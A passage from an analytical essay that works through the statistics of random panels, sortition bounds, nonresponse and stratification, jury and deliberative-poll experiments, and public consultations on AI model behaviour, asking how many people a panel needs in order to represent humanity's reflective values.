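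The core also gives a group its share of resources even if others object to how the group would use it. If 1% of people want to fill their part of the universe with suffering, they are entitled to 1% of the resources for it. The budget model assumes that giving an aim more resources never makes anyone worse off. That is reasonable for public parks but not for CEV, which is partly meant to prevent things like this suffering. A fair division between values would need some limit on what people can do with their share, and the sampling theorem can't provide one.

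### How far an unlucky panel can stray

If designers draw only one panel, they may care less about the average over all possible draws than about the chance of an extremely bad one. Brustle and colleagues address this for a panel that chooses a single point in a metric space and minimises the total distance to its members. Let OPT be the average distance from people to the best point for the population. For any *T* above 2, the panel's choice is within *T* × OPT of that best point with probability at least 1 − δ if the panel has

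*k* = 2 ln(1/δ) / ln( *T*² / (4(*T* − 1)) )

people. This formula has no missing constant, so it gives actual numbers:

| Distance from the best point | People for 95% probability | People for 99.9% probability |
|---|---|---|
| 10 × OPT | 6 | 14 |
| 5 × OPT | 14 | 31 |
| 3 × OPT | 51 | 118 |
| 2.5 × OPT | 147 | 339 |
| 2.1 × OPT | 2,640 | 6,090 |

It matters that OPT is an average, because if it were the total distance for eight billion people, "within three times OPT" would include every possible choice. The paper also scales all distances to be at most 1, so the guarantee with *T* = 3 is informative only if people's average distance from the best point is less than 1/3.

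The formula doesn't depend on the number of options, which can be infinite. To see why, suppose option A is at least *T* × OPT from the best point. By the triangle inequality, a panel member who is close to the best point must be far from A. So if the panel prefers A, its members must on average be at least *T*/2 × OPT from the best point. (This average counts anyone farther away than *T* × OPT as being exactly that far, so a single extreme person can't dominate it.) But the same average over the whole population is at most OPT. With *T* = 3, a panel that prefers A must have an average of at least 1.5 × OPT, and Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance of drawing such a panel to (8/9)^(*k*/2).

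Caragiannis and colleagues had to add up a separate chance of error for every option on a list. Here, every distant option requires the same unusual kind of panel, so we need to count only one chance of error.

The guarantee fails at *T* = 2. Suppose *k* people are at one end of a line, *k* are at the other, and one more person decides which end is best. A panel of *k* people leaves her out more than half the time and then has to guess. Brustle and colleagues show that for any rule the panel uses, there is a case like this in which it picks the wrong end at least a quarter of the time. The wrong end is slightly more than 2 × OPT from the right one. But as with other near-ties, the wrong end is almost as good overall.

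If people form two camps, OPT is the minority's share times the gap between the camps. The minority's position is therefore 10 × OPT from the best point when the split is 90/10, 2.5 × OPT when it is 60/40, and only 2.04 × OPT when it is 51/49. By the formula, ruling out the minority's position with 95% probability takes samples of 6, 147 and about 15,000 people respectively. For the two closer splits, these samples are a little over twice the size given by the direct calculation for two end points.

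### Convergence limits the error

Unless every available option is bad, OPT mostly measures how far apart people are. If everyone's own ideal is among the options, OPT is between half and all of the average distance between two random people. So if reflection brings people's values closer together, it also limits how far a panel can stray.

Suppose people's answers after reflection are on average 1 point from the best answer on a 100-point scale. A panel of 51 people will then choose an answer within 3 points of the best one with 95% probability. If the average distance is 20 points, the same panel's answer is only guaranteed to be within 60 points with that probability, which rules out very little. The theorem also limits how much panels differ. If OPT is the average distance, two panels of 51 will both choose answers within 3 × OPT of the best one with at least 90% probability, so their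 answers will be within 6 × OPT of each other.

The designers wouldn't know OPT, and a panel tends to understate how much people disagree. But the designers could draw a second random sample and measure its average distance from the panel's choice. If the average for the whole population is *c*, then OPT is at most *c*, because the best point is at least as close to people on average. By the triangle inequality, the best point is then at most 2*c* from the panel's choice. If *c* is 4 points, the panel has missed by at most 8. With 600 people in the second sample, the designers can be 95% confident that *c* exceeds the measured average by no more than 5% of the maximum distance. This check works for a panel of any size, however it reached its choice.

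Keeping a panel from going badly wrong takes far fewer people than making it nearly as good as the whole population. In a space with *t* dimensions, Brustle and colleagues show that the expected distance from people to the panel's choice is within a factor 1 + ε of the minimum if the panel size is of order

*t* log(1/ε) / ε²

Roughly, *t* is the number of independent ways the options can vary. If a verdict on the future consists of 100 separate percentages, *t* is 100. The proof uses the outlier theorem to ignore everything outside a ball around the best point, then covers the ball with a grid of about (1/ε)ᵗ options. Both the radius of the ball and the spacing of the grid are proportional to OPT. If people's values converge, the ball and the grid shrink together, so the number of options the panel has to tell apart stays the same. Convergence therefore makes the error smaller in absolute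 terms, but it doesn't reduce the panel size in this bound. For one common distance measure, a panel of order *t*/ε² people is also necessary.

### An earlier bound that needs only rankings

Minimising total distance requires the panel to know how strongly its members feel. *Concentration of Distortion* (Fain, Fan and Munagala, 2020) assumes only that people can say which of two options they prefer. It aims to limit the risk of a very bad outcome, which the average can hide. Suppose one person in eight billion is at option B and everyone else is at option A. A random dictator has a one in eight billion chance of choosing B, which would make the total distance about eight billion times the minimum. That possibility adds only about 1 to the average ratio of total distance to the minimum, but about eight billion to the average squared ratio.

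Their method draws 2*j* − 1 random people, asks each for a favourite option, and lets the same people vote on those favourites by Copeland's rule. The *j*th moment of the distortion is the average of the ratio's *j*th power, brought back to the original scale by taking the *j*th root. With this method it is at most 17, regardless of how many people or options there are. Markov's inequality (which says that a quantity can't often be many times its average) then limits the chance that the total distance exceeds *c* times the minimum to

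(17/*c*)ʲ

for *c* of at least 17. With nine people, *j* is 5, and the chance of exceeding 34 times the minimum is about 3%. Two more people halve it. Fain and colleagues also prove that no method of this kind that treats people equally can bound the *j*th moment with fewer than 2*j* − 1 people. If the whole population can vote on the proposals, *j* random people are enough to make them, and the 17 falls to about 11.

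In both this result and the outlier theorem, the chance of a very bad choice falls exponentially with the number of people. But 17 times the minimum is a lot, and this result gives no useful guarantee below that, however many people are sampled. Under the outlier theorem, the total distance is at most *T* + 1 times the minimum, so a choice that minimises the total distance for 51 people stays within 4 times the minimum for everyone with 95% probability. The bound of 17 is higher partly because this result uses only rankings, though Fain and colleagues expect that a better proof could lower it.

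In a simulation, the method did much better than its guarantee. The researchers used votes from 945 people in Cambridge, Massachusetts, who had each chosen their preferred set from 23 public projects with a budget of $600,000. They measured the distance between two sets by how much the sets overlapped, and ran each method 1,000 times. A few extra voters made the results much more consistent than a random dictator's, and better on average. But the researchers assumed these distances, and nobody asked the voters to compare each other's choices.

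### If people decline or influence one another

Like the polling formulas, the bounds in Brustle and colleagues assume a random draw in which everyone chosen takes part. *Maximally Random Sortition* (2026) calls this unrealistic because many people won't agree to participate. Organisers instead invite a large random group and draw the panel from those who volunteer, with quotas for characteristics such as sex and education. Without quotas, according to *The New Mathematics of Democracy* (2026), the panel would probably be older and better educated than the population. *Near-Optimal Dropout-Robust Sortition* (2025) notes that even with quotas, some members drop out on or around the first day, which can leave the panel too small or unbalance it. Brustle and colleagues leave open how quotas would change the required panel size.

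The outlier theorem still gives a bound when some people refuse to take part, but the bound is weaker. Its proof depends only on how far the people who could be drawn are, on average, from the best point for everyone. If a fraction *r* of humanity would take part, that average can't be more than OPT/*r*, even if the people who refuse are those closest to the best point. A uniform draw from the willing is therefore within *T* × OPT/*r* of that point with the same probability as before. If half of humanity would take part, the bound for 51 people is 6 × OPT instead of 3 × OPT. If only one person in twenty would, the bound is 60 × OPT, which is useful only if people agree very closely. A larger panel doesn't help much, because *T* can't go below 2. An AI that extrapolated people from information it already had might avoid refusals, but the same limit would apply if there were people it couldn't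 model.

The theorems also assume that nobody's position depends on who else is on the panel, which is true when people reflect alone. Suppose people reflecting alone would end up 1 point from the best answer on average, but conversation shifts a whole panel by 10 points. A panel of 51 could then miss the best answer by 13 points instead of 3.

Conversation can also make a panel look more reliable than it is. Members who conform to one another end up with similar views, so their average distance from the panel's choice is small even if humanity's average distance from it is large. If the aim is to find out what people would conclude by themselves, a second sample whose members reflect separately would reveal the problem, because they would be much farther from the panel's choice than the panel's members are.

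## Drawing real people from the whole world

In 2021, a group of civil society organisations recruited about 100 people to deliberate about the climate crisis on humanity's behalf. This panel, the Global Assembly, met online for 68 hours over 11 weeks and wrote a declaration for COP26, that year's UN climate summit. *Global Assembly on the Climate and Ecological Crisis* (Curato, Chalaye and colleagues, 2023), an evaluation of the project, calls it the world's first global citizens' assembly. The evaluation and the organisers' own accounts show where a real draw from the whole world differs from the random draw in the theorems.

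### From a map to a panel

Nobody has a list of everyone alive, so the organisers drew places before they drew people. According to Global Assembly's *The Core Assembly*, they began in June 2021 by picking 100 points on the globe at random. They used NASA data on population density to make crowded areas more likely to get a point, and capped the number of points the most populous countries could get. They then looked for a "community host" near each point, such as a library, a sports club or a faith group. Each host was supposed to find four to six willing people within 200 km. A second lottery chose one person per point from the resulting 675 candidates, so that the panel would match the world's population on gender, age, education and attitude to climate change.

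Drawing places first can, in principle, give everyone the same chance. Suppose the world has *N* people and some area has *A* of them. If the area's chance of getting a point is 100*A*/*N*, and the host picks one of its *A* residents at random, each resident's chance is

(100*A*/*N*) × (1/*A*) = 100/*N*

The size of the area cancels out, so someone in Mumbai and a herder in Mongolia would each have about one chance in 80 million of being chosen. But this requires the host to choose at random among everyone in the area, and a circle with a radius of 200 km is nearly as large as Greece.

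On paper, the panel matched its targets closely:

| | World target | Panel |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 49.6% | 50% |
| Under 25 | 20.6% | 20% |
| 60 or over | 18.1% | 17% |
| Never went to school, or left before 12 | 32.5% | 32% |
| Left education at 20 or later | 16.0% | 21% |
| Think climate change is a global crisis | 58.9% | 60% |
| Think it isn't | 33.1% | 32% |

The second lottery came closer to these targets than a simple random sample of 100 would, since such a sample would typically miss each one by 4 or 5 points. But the age targets leave out children under 15, who make up about a quarter of humanity and whom CEV is supposed to include.

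The 100 points fell in 49 countries. China and India got 18 each, almost exactly their shares of the world's population. Mexico and Japan, each with about 1.6% of the world's people, got none. A draw of 100 random points misses a country of that size about 20% of the time. Curato and colleagues note that the draw also missed several of the places most affected by climate change, including Haiti and the Pacific islands.

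### What 100 people can show

Even if the Global Assembly's 100 members had been a simple random sample, with the usual 10-point margin of error, the margin for the 18 members from China would have been about 23 points.

One percent of humanity is about 80 million people, roughly the population of Germany. A random sample of 100 people has a 37% chance of including nobody from a group that size and a 37% chance of including exactly one, so about three-quarters of such samples would include at most one member. A lone member can tell the others what worries her, but she can't show them how much people in her group disagree with each other.

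The organisers of the 2021 assembly hoped to draw 1,000 points in future. Their successor, the Global Citizens' Assembly, has so far kept to about 100 people. It worked with Brazil's presidency of the COP30 climate summit to set up a citizens' track, then ran an assembly on food and climate from January to March 2026. Its *22 Calls to Action* reports that 105 people from 60 countries and territories deliberated for 42 hours and agreed on 22 recommendations about how people grow, share and eat food. The organisers again used a lottery and local hosts, and this time also tried to reflect the world's range of incomes.

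Global Citizens' Assembly's *Global assemblies* gives better and more intimate conversations as the reason for the small size. This is a reasonable trade if the purpose is to produce good proposals. But for measuring what humanity would conclude, the five extra people reduce the margin of error only from 9.8 points to 9.6. Covering more countries doesn't necessarily help either, because a panel with one person from each of 105 countries would give India, with nearly 18% of humanity, as many seats as Malta.

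### Where the draw stopped being random

The organisers say that hosts recruited mostly by talking to people on the street and knocking on doors. But some of the people involved told Curato and colleagues that several members already knew their hosts from language courses or from working together in civil society organisations, and some members called their hosts friends. The rules required at least two degrees of separation between host and member.

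The hosts had understandable reasons. They were short of time, and many areas were under pandemic lockdown. Some hosts worked in places with armed conflict, or a long way from the point on the map. In authoritarian countries, it was hard to approach strangers about an online political event. One host in a Latin American city refused to recruit on the street because any stranger might be a criminal. Others had trouble finding elderly people who would take part, or people who didn't believe in climate change.

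It isn't clear how common this was. The evaluators interviewed 48 people and deliberately sought out disadvantaged members, so their interviews can't give a reliable percentage. The panel wasn't full of activists, since 49% of members were hardly or not at all interested in politics at the start, according to the organisers' report, Global Assembly (2022). Of the 99 people who convened, 98 stayed to the end, which is impressive for an unfamiliar process lasting weeks. But that retention rate doesn't show how many people turned the hosts down, because all 675 candidates had already agreed to be in the pool.

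Language may have affected who joined the panel and what they contributed. Some members hesitated to join because they didn't speak English, and agreed only after hosts promised them translators. Translation quality varied, and Curato and colleagues think this may have kept some members from fully expressing their views.

The evaluators also found less variety in what members said than in who they were. Almost a third of members had said that climate change isn't a global crisis, but climate denial didn't feature in the discussions, and neither did deep criticism of capitalism. Recruiting through civil society networks might explain some of this. The evaluators suggest another cause, which is that the experts who advised the assembly framed the evidence in a way that left out some positions. (Someone can also doubt that climate change is a crisis without denying that it is happening.)

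Drawing several people from each location can make a sample less informative if neighbours think alike. The Global Assembly avoided this problem by taking only one person per point. Suppose a larger assembly took ten people from each of 100 points, and the correlation between neighbours' answers was 0.1. The variance of the average answer would be 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9 times as large as for 1,000 people drawn independently. The effective sample size would be about 530, meaning that about 530 people drawn independently would give as much information. Drawing 1,000 separate points would avoid this loss but would require finding 1,000 hosts.

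### Why a larger sample doesn't remove bias

Refusals do more damage than clustering because they can push every sample in the same direction. Suppose that humanity is evenly split on some proposal, but 60% of its supporters would accept an invitation to take part and only 40% of its opponents would. Of every 100 people the organisers invite, 30 supporters and 20 opponents accept. Supporters are therefore 60% of those who take part, and the result is on average 10 points too high:

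| People who take part | Typical sampling error | Bias | Typical total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.9 points | 10 points | 11.1 points |
| 1,000 | 1.5 points | 10 points | 10.1 points |
| 10,000 | 0.5 points | 10 points | 10.0 points |
| 1 million | 0.05 points | 10 points | 10.0 points |

The total squared error is the square of the sampling error plus the square of the bias, so beyond a few hundred people it is nearly all bias. A larger sample can also mislead the organisers more, by making them very confident in a wrong answer. The usual 95% margin around the result includes the true figure of 50% almost half the time with 100 people, but almost never with 1,000.

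People whom the organisers can't reach at all cause the same kind of error, known as coverage bias. Its size is

share of people missing × (average among those reached − average among those missing)

If 10% of people are out of reach and their support is 30 points lower than everyone else's, the result will be 3 points too high, which is about as large as the margin of error for a random sample of 1,000. The organisers can't calculate this bias from the sample, because it includes none of the people who are out of reach.

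### Choosing a fixed number from each group

Organisers can remove some of the luck from a draw by stratified sampling. They divide the population into groups, or strata, and fill each group's share of the seats by drawing at random from that group. If they stratify by sex and half the population are women, half the panel will be women.

Organisers can't set a quota for every combination of characteristics. Two genders, four age bands, three levels of education and three attitudes to climate change make 72 combinations, even without counting where people live, and the Global Assembly had only 100 seats. *Boosting Sortition via Proportional Representation* (2024) points out that if organisers instead set a separate quota for each characteristic, a panel can meet every quota and still have no high-income black women.

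Benadè, Gölz and Procaccia (2019), in *No Stratification Without Representation*, ask how stratification affects groups that organisers can't identify. They worry most about opinions, because an unlucky draw could give one side an undeserved majority. Organisers can't set quotas for informed opinions, since people only form them by learning and deliberating. The same is true of extrapolated values.

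In one of their examples, a population has 500 women and 500 men, and 90% of the women but 10% of the men hold some opinion. A random panel of 20 will contain ten people with this opinion on average, but the actual number will typically be off by 2.2. If the organisers draw ten women and ten men at random, the typical deviation falls to 1.3, even though they never asked anyone about the opinion.

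The size of the improvement depends on how much the strata differ. Let *p* be the share of the population that holds the opinion, *pᵢ* the share in stratum *i*, and *wᵢ* that stratum's share of the population. For a panel of *k* people from a large population, the variance in the number who hold the opinion is

- random draw: *k* *p*(1 − *p*)
- stratified draw: *k* *p*(1 − *p*) − *k* Σ *wᵢ*(*pᵢ* − *p*)²

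In the example, the variance for a random draw is 20 × 0.25 = 5. The share in each stratum differs from the overall share of 0.5 by 0.4, so stratifying reduces the variance by 20 × 0.16 = 3.2, to 1.8. If women and men were equally likely to hold the opinion, stratifying would not reduce the variance.

A complication is that a stratum may be entitled to 3.4 seats. Benadè and colleagues handle this by lining everyone up, one stratum after another, and cutting the line into *k* equal blocks with one seat each. If a block lies across the border between two strata, a lottery gives its seat to one of them, with odds that depend on how much of the block each occupies. Everyone still has the same chance of selection. They prove that if every stratum is entitled to at least one seat, stratification can't multiply the variance by more than

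(*n* − 1) / (*n* − *k*)

where *n* is the size of the population. For 100 people out of eight billion, this factor is about 1.00000001. *Why stratification may hurt, & how much* (2008) shows that stratified sampling can indeed be worse than simple random sampling, but when the population is this large and no stratum is too small for a seat, the possible harm is negligible.

The gains can also be small. Benadè and colleagues tested the method on American survey data from 2014 and 2016, with panels of 50. One of the researchers designed the strata without seeing the opinions the team would test them on. His strata reduced the variance for every opinion tested, and for several of them by as much as adding more than four members to a random panel would. Before the effects of rounding seats, variance fell by about 15% for views on income inequality but only about 4% for views on spending on parks.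 Even a 15% reduction in variance would shrink a 10-point margin of error only to about 9.2 points.

The researchers also prove that if two methods both give everyone an equal chance of selection, and one has a lower variance for some group, it has a higher variance for some other group. Stratifying therefore helps only if the opinions that matter are related to characteristics the organisers can see. This is probably true of present opinions. It may be less true of extrapolated values, because reflection might change the views that people hold because of where they grew up. But the organisers would lose almost nothing by stratifying anyway.

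Stratification corrects only for differences in refusal rates between strata. If women accept invitations more often than men, a quota for men restores the balance. But suppose the acceptance rates in the example, 60% for supporters and 40% for opponents, are the same among women and men. The organisers can then fill both quotas exactly and the result will still be 10 points too high. Benadè and colleagues assume that everyone selected takes part and leave refusals as an open problem. They suggest replacing someone who declines with the most similar person available, but warn that this could be unfair or open to manipulation.

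### The samples behind public input on AI

AI developers have asked members of the public, usually about 1,000 of them, how their models should behave. In *Collective Constitutional AI* (2023), Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project had about 1,000 American adults propose principles for a chatbot and vote on them. The organisers matched the group to the US population on characteristics such as age and income. But people outside the United States, about 96% of humanity, had no chance of taking part.

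Later consultations have covered more of the world. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes how the company surveyed over 1,000 people worldwide and compared their views with its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. The company found that people largely agreed with the document, and made changes where they didn't. LLMBase's summary, *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), puts the agreement at 80% and says that participants were originally from more than 50 countries. The Collective Intelligence Project also runs Global Dialogues, a series of surveys of roughly 1,000 people each, drawn from dozens of countries.

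Increasing a random sample from 100 people to 1,000 would reduce the chance of missing a group that makes up 1% of humanity from 37% to less than one in 20,000. The larger sample would still reveal little about individual countries. If it were spread evenly over 50 countries, each would have only 20 people and a margin of error of about 22 points. Counting countries of origin can also make a sample look more global than it is, because someone who left Nigeria as a child and lives in London counts as Nigerian.

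Leaving out people who can't take part is probably a bigger problem than surveying too few people. Suppose that a quarter of humanity has no chance of joining an online survey, and that 80% of everyone else agrees with a developer's rules. The figure for all of humanity could then be anywhere from 60% (0.75 × 80%), if nobody in the missing quarter agrees, to 85%, if they all do. Surveying a million more people online wouldn't narrow this range, but interviewing 400 randomly chosen people from the missing quarter and 1,000 from the rest would reduce the uncertainty to about 2 points either way.

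## Juries and citizens' panels repeated on the same question

A developer who surveys 1,000 people can't see what another 1,000 would have answered. Polling formulas predict how far apart two such results would be, but they no longer do so once people deliberate. The only direct evidence then comes from putting the same question to several groups. Some of the largest experiments of this kind used juries.

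### Juries whose members never met

Kahneman, Schkade and Sunstein (1998), in *Shared Outrage and Erratic Awards*, studied punitive damages, which a court awards to punish a wrongdoer on top of compensating the victim. Sunstein, Kahneman and Schkade (1997), in *Assessing Punitive Damages*, describe the same experiment for a legal audience. They recruited 899 people from the voter rolls of Travis County, Texas. Each person read ten cases in which an injured customer sued a company, and assumed that the court had already awarded $200,000 in compensation. The researchers varied the size of the company and the severity of the harm to make 28 versions of the cases. One group rated how outrageous the company's behaviour was from 0 to 6, another rated how severely to punish it on the same scale, and a third named a sum in dollars.

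The participants never deliberated. Instead, the researchers assembled synthetic juries by computer. For each version of a case, they drew 12 answers at random, allowing repeats, and treated the median (the middle answer) as the jury's verdict. They did this 60 times over for all 28 versions and calculated the correlation between every two sets of verdicts. A correlation near 1 means that a fresh set of juries would treat the cases much as the first set did, and a correlation near 0 means that it wouldn't. These are the typical values:

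| Judgment | Juries of 12 | Juries of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Outrage, 0 to 6 | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| Punishment, 0 to 6 | 0.89 | 0.97 |
| Dollars | 0.42 | 0.80 |

The correlation between two sets of juries is roughly V/(V + E), where V is the variance between cases and E is the variance between juries that hear the same case. A correlation of 0.89 means E is about an eighth of V. A correlation of 0.42 means E is about 1.4 times V, so the size of an award depended more on which jury heard the case than on what the company had done. In one case, the median award was $2 million, but 95% of juries awarded between $500,000 and $15 million.

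This happened even though people largely agreed on which cases deserved more punishment. Men and women, rich and poor, and black, white and Hispanic participants ranked the cases in nearly the same order, with correlations between groups of 0.96 to 0.99. Women did want slightly harsher punishment than men, by 0.37 points on the six-point scale. The researchers concluded that people share a sense of how bad an action is but have no shared way of turning it into money. A dollar scale has no upper end, and nobody had told the participants what a typical award looks like.

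The punishment ratings predicted the whole group's median dollar awards better than the dollar juries' awards did, with a correlation of 0.77 versus 0.69. Sunstein and colleagues therefore suggested having juries rate cases on a fixed scale and converting the ratings into dollars with a formula based on data from the whole population.

When a verdict depends on how strongly people want things, the sample may have to be much larger if panel members rate their wishes with any number they choose than if they use a scale with fixed ends. But on a scale from 0 to 6, they can't show that one person has 100 times as much to lose as another, which is sometimes the most important fact about a plan.

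### What discussion did to the verdicts

All the variation between synthetic juries comes from who was drawn. The researchers used the median because it had predicted group verdicts well in earlier experiments, but they warned that discussion can push a group towards an extreme.

To test the effect of real discussion, Sunstein, Kahneman and Schkade (2000), in *Deliberating about Dollars*, ran more than 500 mock juries of about six people each, with over 3,000 members in total, and compared each jury's verdict with its members' earlier judgments. Dollar awards tended to end up above the median of the members' earlier figures. The researchers attribute this "severity shift" to arguments for a higher award being more persuasive than arguments for a lower one. When juries used a rating scale, deliberation raised high ratings and lowered low ones. Deliberation also made dollar awards even less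 predictable.

Adding more juries would not average out the severity shift, because the shift moves most juries in the same direction. The shift is a bias if people are meant to reflect alone, but under Fishkin's standard it may be part of the right answer.

Discussion can also magnify the differences in ratings that random selection creates between panels. If it multiplies every panel's distance from the middle of a 100-point scale by 1.5, two panels that start at 48 and 52 will finish at 47 and 53. The standard deviation due to sampling grows by half, so the organisers need 2.25 times as many people for the same precision.

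In the extreme case, every juror adopts the view of the initial majority. If 60% of the population would say yes, a random jury of 11 starts with a majority for yes about 75% of the time, so the average final support across thousands of juries will be about 75% rather than 60%. With juries of 101, it will be about 98%. Running more juries makes the average more precise, but the value it approaches depends partly on the size of each jury.

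### When people can see what others chose

Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, studied how people influence each other without discussion. They created an online music market where 14,341 participants could download songs they hadn't heard before. Some participants couldn't see other people's choices. Others joined one of eight separate copies of the market and saw how often earlier participants in that copy had downloaded each song.

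If people had ignored these counts, the copies would have differed only because of who happened to join them. Instead, stronger social influence made popular songs more popular and made it harder to predict which songs would succeed. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but any other result was possible.

Pólya's urn, a standard model, shows how this can happen. An urn contains one red ball and one blue ball. Someone draws a ball at random and puts it back with another of the same colour, then repeats this many times. The share of red balls soon stops changing much within a run, but it is equally likely to settle anywhere between 0% and 100%, with a standard deviation of 29 percentage points between runs.

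Much weaker influence can also matter. If the urn starts with 50 balls of each colour, each new ball changes the mix by at most half a percentage point, so an observer might not notice any influence. Yet across repeated runs, the share of red settles at values with a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points. A thousand people who chose this way one after another would give about as much information as 92 who chose independently.

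Participants in the music market saw only what others had chosen, not why. Members of a deliberating panel also exchange reasons, which might lead different panels to the same conclusion if some reasons are better than others. The results for the best and worst songs fit this idea, since quality limited how far influence could move them, while luck could rearrange the many songs in between.

### Citizens' panels held more than once

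Few organisers have repeated a citizens' panel to measure how much the outcome varies. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021) describes a study that comes fairly close, with two five-day juries of 18 people each in the UK, one in Manchester and one in Coventry. Jurors compared three AI systems that differed in accuracy and in how well they could explain their decisions, then voted for one in each of four scenarios, two in healthcare and two in other fields. Taken together, jurors preferred accuracy in the healthcare scenarios but gave explanations at least equal weight in the others.

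The juries were too small for a match or mismatch between the two cities to mean much. If 70% of the public would choose accuracy, the votes of two random juries of 18 could differ by 30 points by chance. The contrast between healthcare and other fields is more reliable than any single percentage because the same people voted in all four scenarios. A jury with unusually many people who preferred explanations would have tended to favour them in every scenario.

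The two juries had different members, but they weren't fully independent. Both received the same charge, according to the Jefferson Center, a non-profit that designed them with a British partner. If the materials made accuracy sound more valuable than it is, both juries would have made the same mistake. In *Accuracy and Explainability in Artificial Intelligence*, McGrath (2021) draws on extra measures and different forms of explanation to argue that the findings might have been different. A third jury given the original materials couldn't test this, even if it agreed with the first two. The question mattered in practice because ICO (2019), an interim report by the UK's data protection regulator and the Alan Turing Institute, drew on the juries in planning guidance on explaining AI decisions.

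Repetition has been a normal part of the German planning cell since the 1970s. In this method, devised by the sociologist Peter Dienel, about 25 randomly chosen people work on a question for several days. Several cells usually follow the same programme, in parallel or one after another, and the organisers combine their recommendations in one report. This limits the effect of a single unusual group. But the cells also share the programme's choice of topics and experts, and a combined report can hide how much they disagreed, so measuring process variation requires each cell's separate votes.

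In the 1990s, eight electricity companies in Texas each held a deliberative poll of their own customers. The average share of participants willing to pay more for renewable energy rose from about half to over 80%. This is better evidence than one poll would be because each company drew a separate sample, but the polls shared a method and many academic advisers. They also covered different parts of the state, so any differences between their results reflect both variation in the process and real differences between customers.

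Repeating a poll doesn't correct for the people who stay away, either. O'Flynn and Sood report in *What Would Dahl Say?* that on average about three-quarters of the people invited to a deliberative poll don't attend. Attendance was nearly 92% in one Chinese poll but about 12% in a Greek one and 4% in an Argentinian one. Those who attend typically know more about politics than those who don't. If every panel attracts the same kind of volunteer, the panels may agree closely with one another but still differ from the population.

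O'Flynn and Sood also describe how some groups are more diverse than others even when organisers assign people at random. A minority may have too few members in some groups to speak up. A minority that makes up 10% of the population will have no members in about a fifth of random groups of 15, one member in about a third, and three or more in less than a fifth.

Unequal participation adds to this. In the online polls they cite, many participants hardly spoke, and those who knew more spoke far more than those who knew less. If five members of a group of 20 have 80% of the influence on its conclusion, divided equally, and the other 15 share the rest, the effective number of voices is about eight. This number is one divided by the sum of the squared shares of influence. The group's conclusion then varies from draw to draw as much as the average of eight people's views would.

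### Did people conform, or change their minds?

Panels might agree because their members found the same reasons convincing or because people like to fit in. In *Beyond Polarization*, Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues (2026) try to separate the two by measuring "opinion mixing", or how much deliberation changes the ranking of participants by their support for a proposal. If everyone moves halfway towards the average, opinions become more alike but the ranking stays the same, whereas it changes if sceptics and supporters switch sides.

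Their measure is Kendall's rank correlation. It takes every pair of participants and checks whether the person who was more in favour before is still more in favour afterwards:

rank correlation = (pairs in the same order − pairs in reversed order) / all pairs

It equals 1 if nobody has changed places and is close to 0 if the new order is unrelated to the old one. The researchers applied it to two deliberative polls held with the technology company Meta. The first, on the metaverse, had 6,342 participants in 32 countries, and the second, on generative AI, had 1,529 in four countries. In both, a control group answered the same two surveys without deliberating.

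| | Rank correlation, deliberators | Rank correlation, controls | Pairs reversed, deliberators | Pairs reversed, controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 0.248 | 0.296 | 37.6% | 35.2% |
| 2023 | 0.327 | 0.385 | 33.7% | 30.8% |

These are the values for the median question. Deliberation had a consistent but small effect. It increased mixing on 69 of 71 questions in 2022 and 41 of 44 in 2023, but added only two or three pairs in every hundred to the roughly one third that changed places when people simply answered the survey again. Those people may have thought further about the question or picked their first number carelessly.

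More mixing doesn't rule out conformity, because the participants talked in small rooms and the measure compares people across all of them. Suppose members of one room start at 2 and 8 on a ten-point scale, members of another at 4 and 9, and everyone moves almost all the way to their room's average. The first room ends near 5 and the second near 6.5, so the person who started at 8 is now below the person who started at 4, although everyone only conformed. Calculating the rank correlation within each room would separate the two explanations better, since moving everyone towards the room's average doesn't change their order within the room.

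Goyal and colleagues studied a third event, held with American colleges and universities in 2021, using a language model to code 6,232 statements from 116 room discussions. They rated each statement from 0 to 2 for its support for the proposal and from 1 to 5 for how well examples or anecdotes backed it up. For each extra point of average support in a room, participants' opinions shifted by 1.6 points on a ten-point scale. Among people who hadn't spoken about that proposal, the shift was 1.2 points. The association between support and opinion change was stronger where speakers justified their support better, rising from 1.6 to about 2.1 points with one extra point of justification. Novel arguments did not detectably strengthen it.

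This is some evidence that arguments persuaded people, since good justification shouldn't matter if they were only following the majority. The evidence is indirect because nobody randomly assigned arguments to groups. People may have changed their minds after reading the briefing material and then spoken in favour of the proposal as a result. The results also suggest that a person's final opinion depends partly on which group she happens to join, which makes verdicts vary.

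In the two Meta polls, the variance of opinions among deliberators fell after a short deliberation by 4.0% on the median question in 2022 and by 9.3% in 2023, compared with 6.8% and 5.8% among the controls. When people answer independently, the required sample shrinks in proportion to the variance, so this convergence would reduce it by less than a tenth. Deliberators became more divided on 39% of the questions in 2022, compared with 3% among the controls. A few online meetings are far from idealized deliberation, but these results don't suggest that talking soon lets one person represent everyone well.

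### How the error falls with more panels

Suppose *R* independent panels of *n* people each deliberate on the same question, and organisers average their verdicts. Let σ² be the variance of individual answers, and let τ be the standard deviation of the shift that discussion adds to a whole panel. One panel's verdict has a variance of σ²/*n* from the draw and τ² from the discussion. If the two are independent, they add up, and averaging *R* panels divides both by *R*:

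variance of the average = σ²/(*Rn*) + τ²/*R*

Adding panels reduces both terms, whereas adding people to existing panels reduces only the first. In the earlier example of 1,000 people, where σ² is 0.25 and τ is 0.05, splitting one panel into ten reduced the standard deviation from 5.2 points to 2.2. Fifty panels of 20 would reduce it to 1.7. It can't fall below 1.6 points, the sampling error for 1,000 people who don't talk to each other.

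Splitting people into more, smaller panels gains nothing if τ² is inversely proportional to panel size *n*. The second term is then a constant divided by *Rn*, so only the total number of people matters. Process variation would behave this way if each member independently added a little randomness, but not if one persuasive expert or early remark could sway a panel of any size.

Setting up a panel also costs something. If the fixed cost of a panel equals the cost of *F* extra members, the most accurate use of a given budget is to have panels of

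*n* = (σ/τ) √*F*

people. With the same σ and τ, σ/τ is 10. If a panel's venue, moderators and experts cost as much as 16 members, the best size is 40 people, which happens to be the median size of real panels. If they cost as much as 100 members, it is 100. The best size doesn't depend on the budget, so an organiser with more money should hold more panels rather than bigger ones.

Organisers of a single large event can get some of this benefit by having people talk in small groups. If each group has *g* members and the correlation between members' final answers is ρ, the variance of the overall average is larger than for independent people by a factor called the design effect:

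1 + (*g* − 1)ρ

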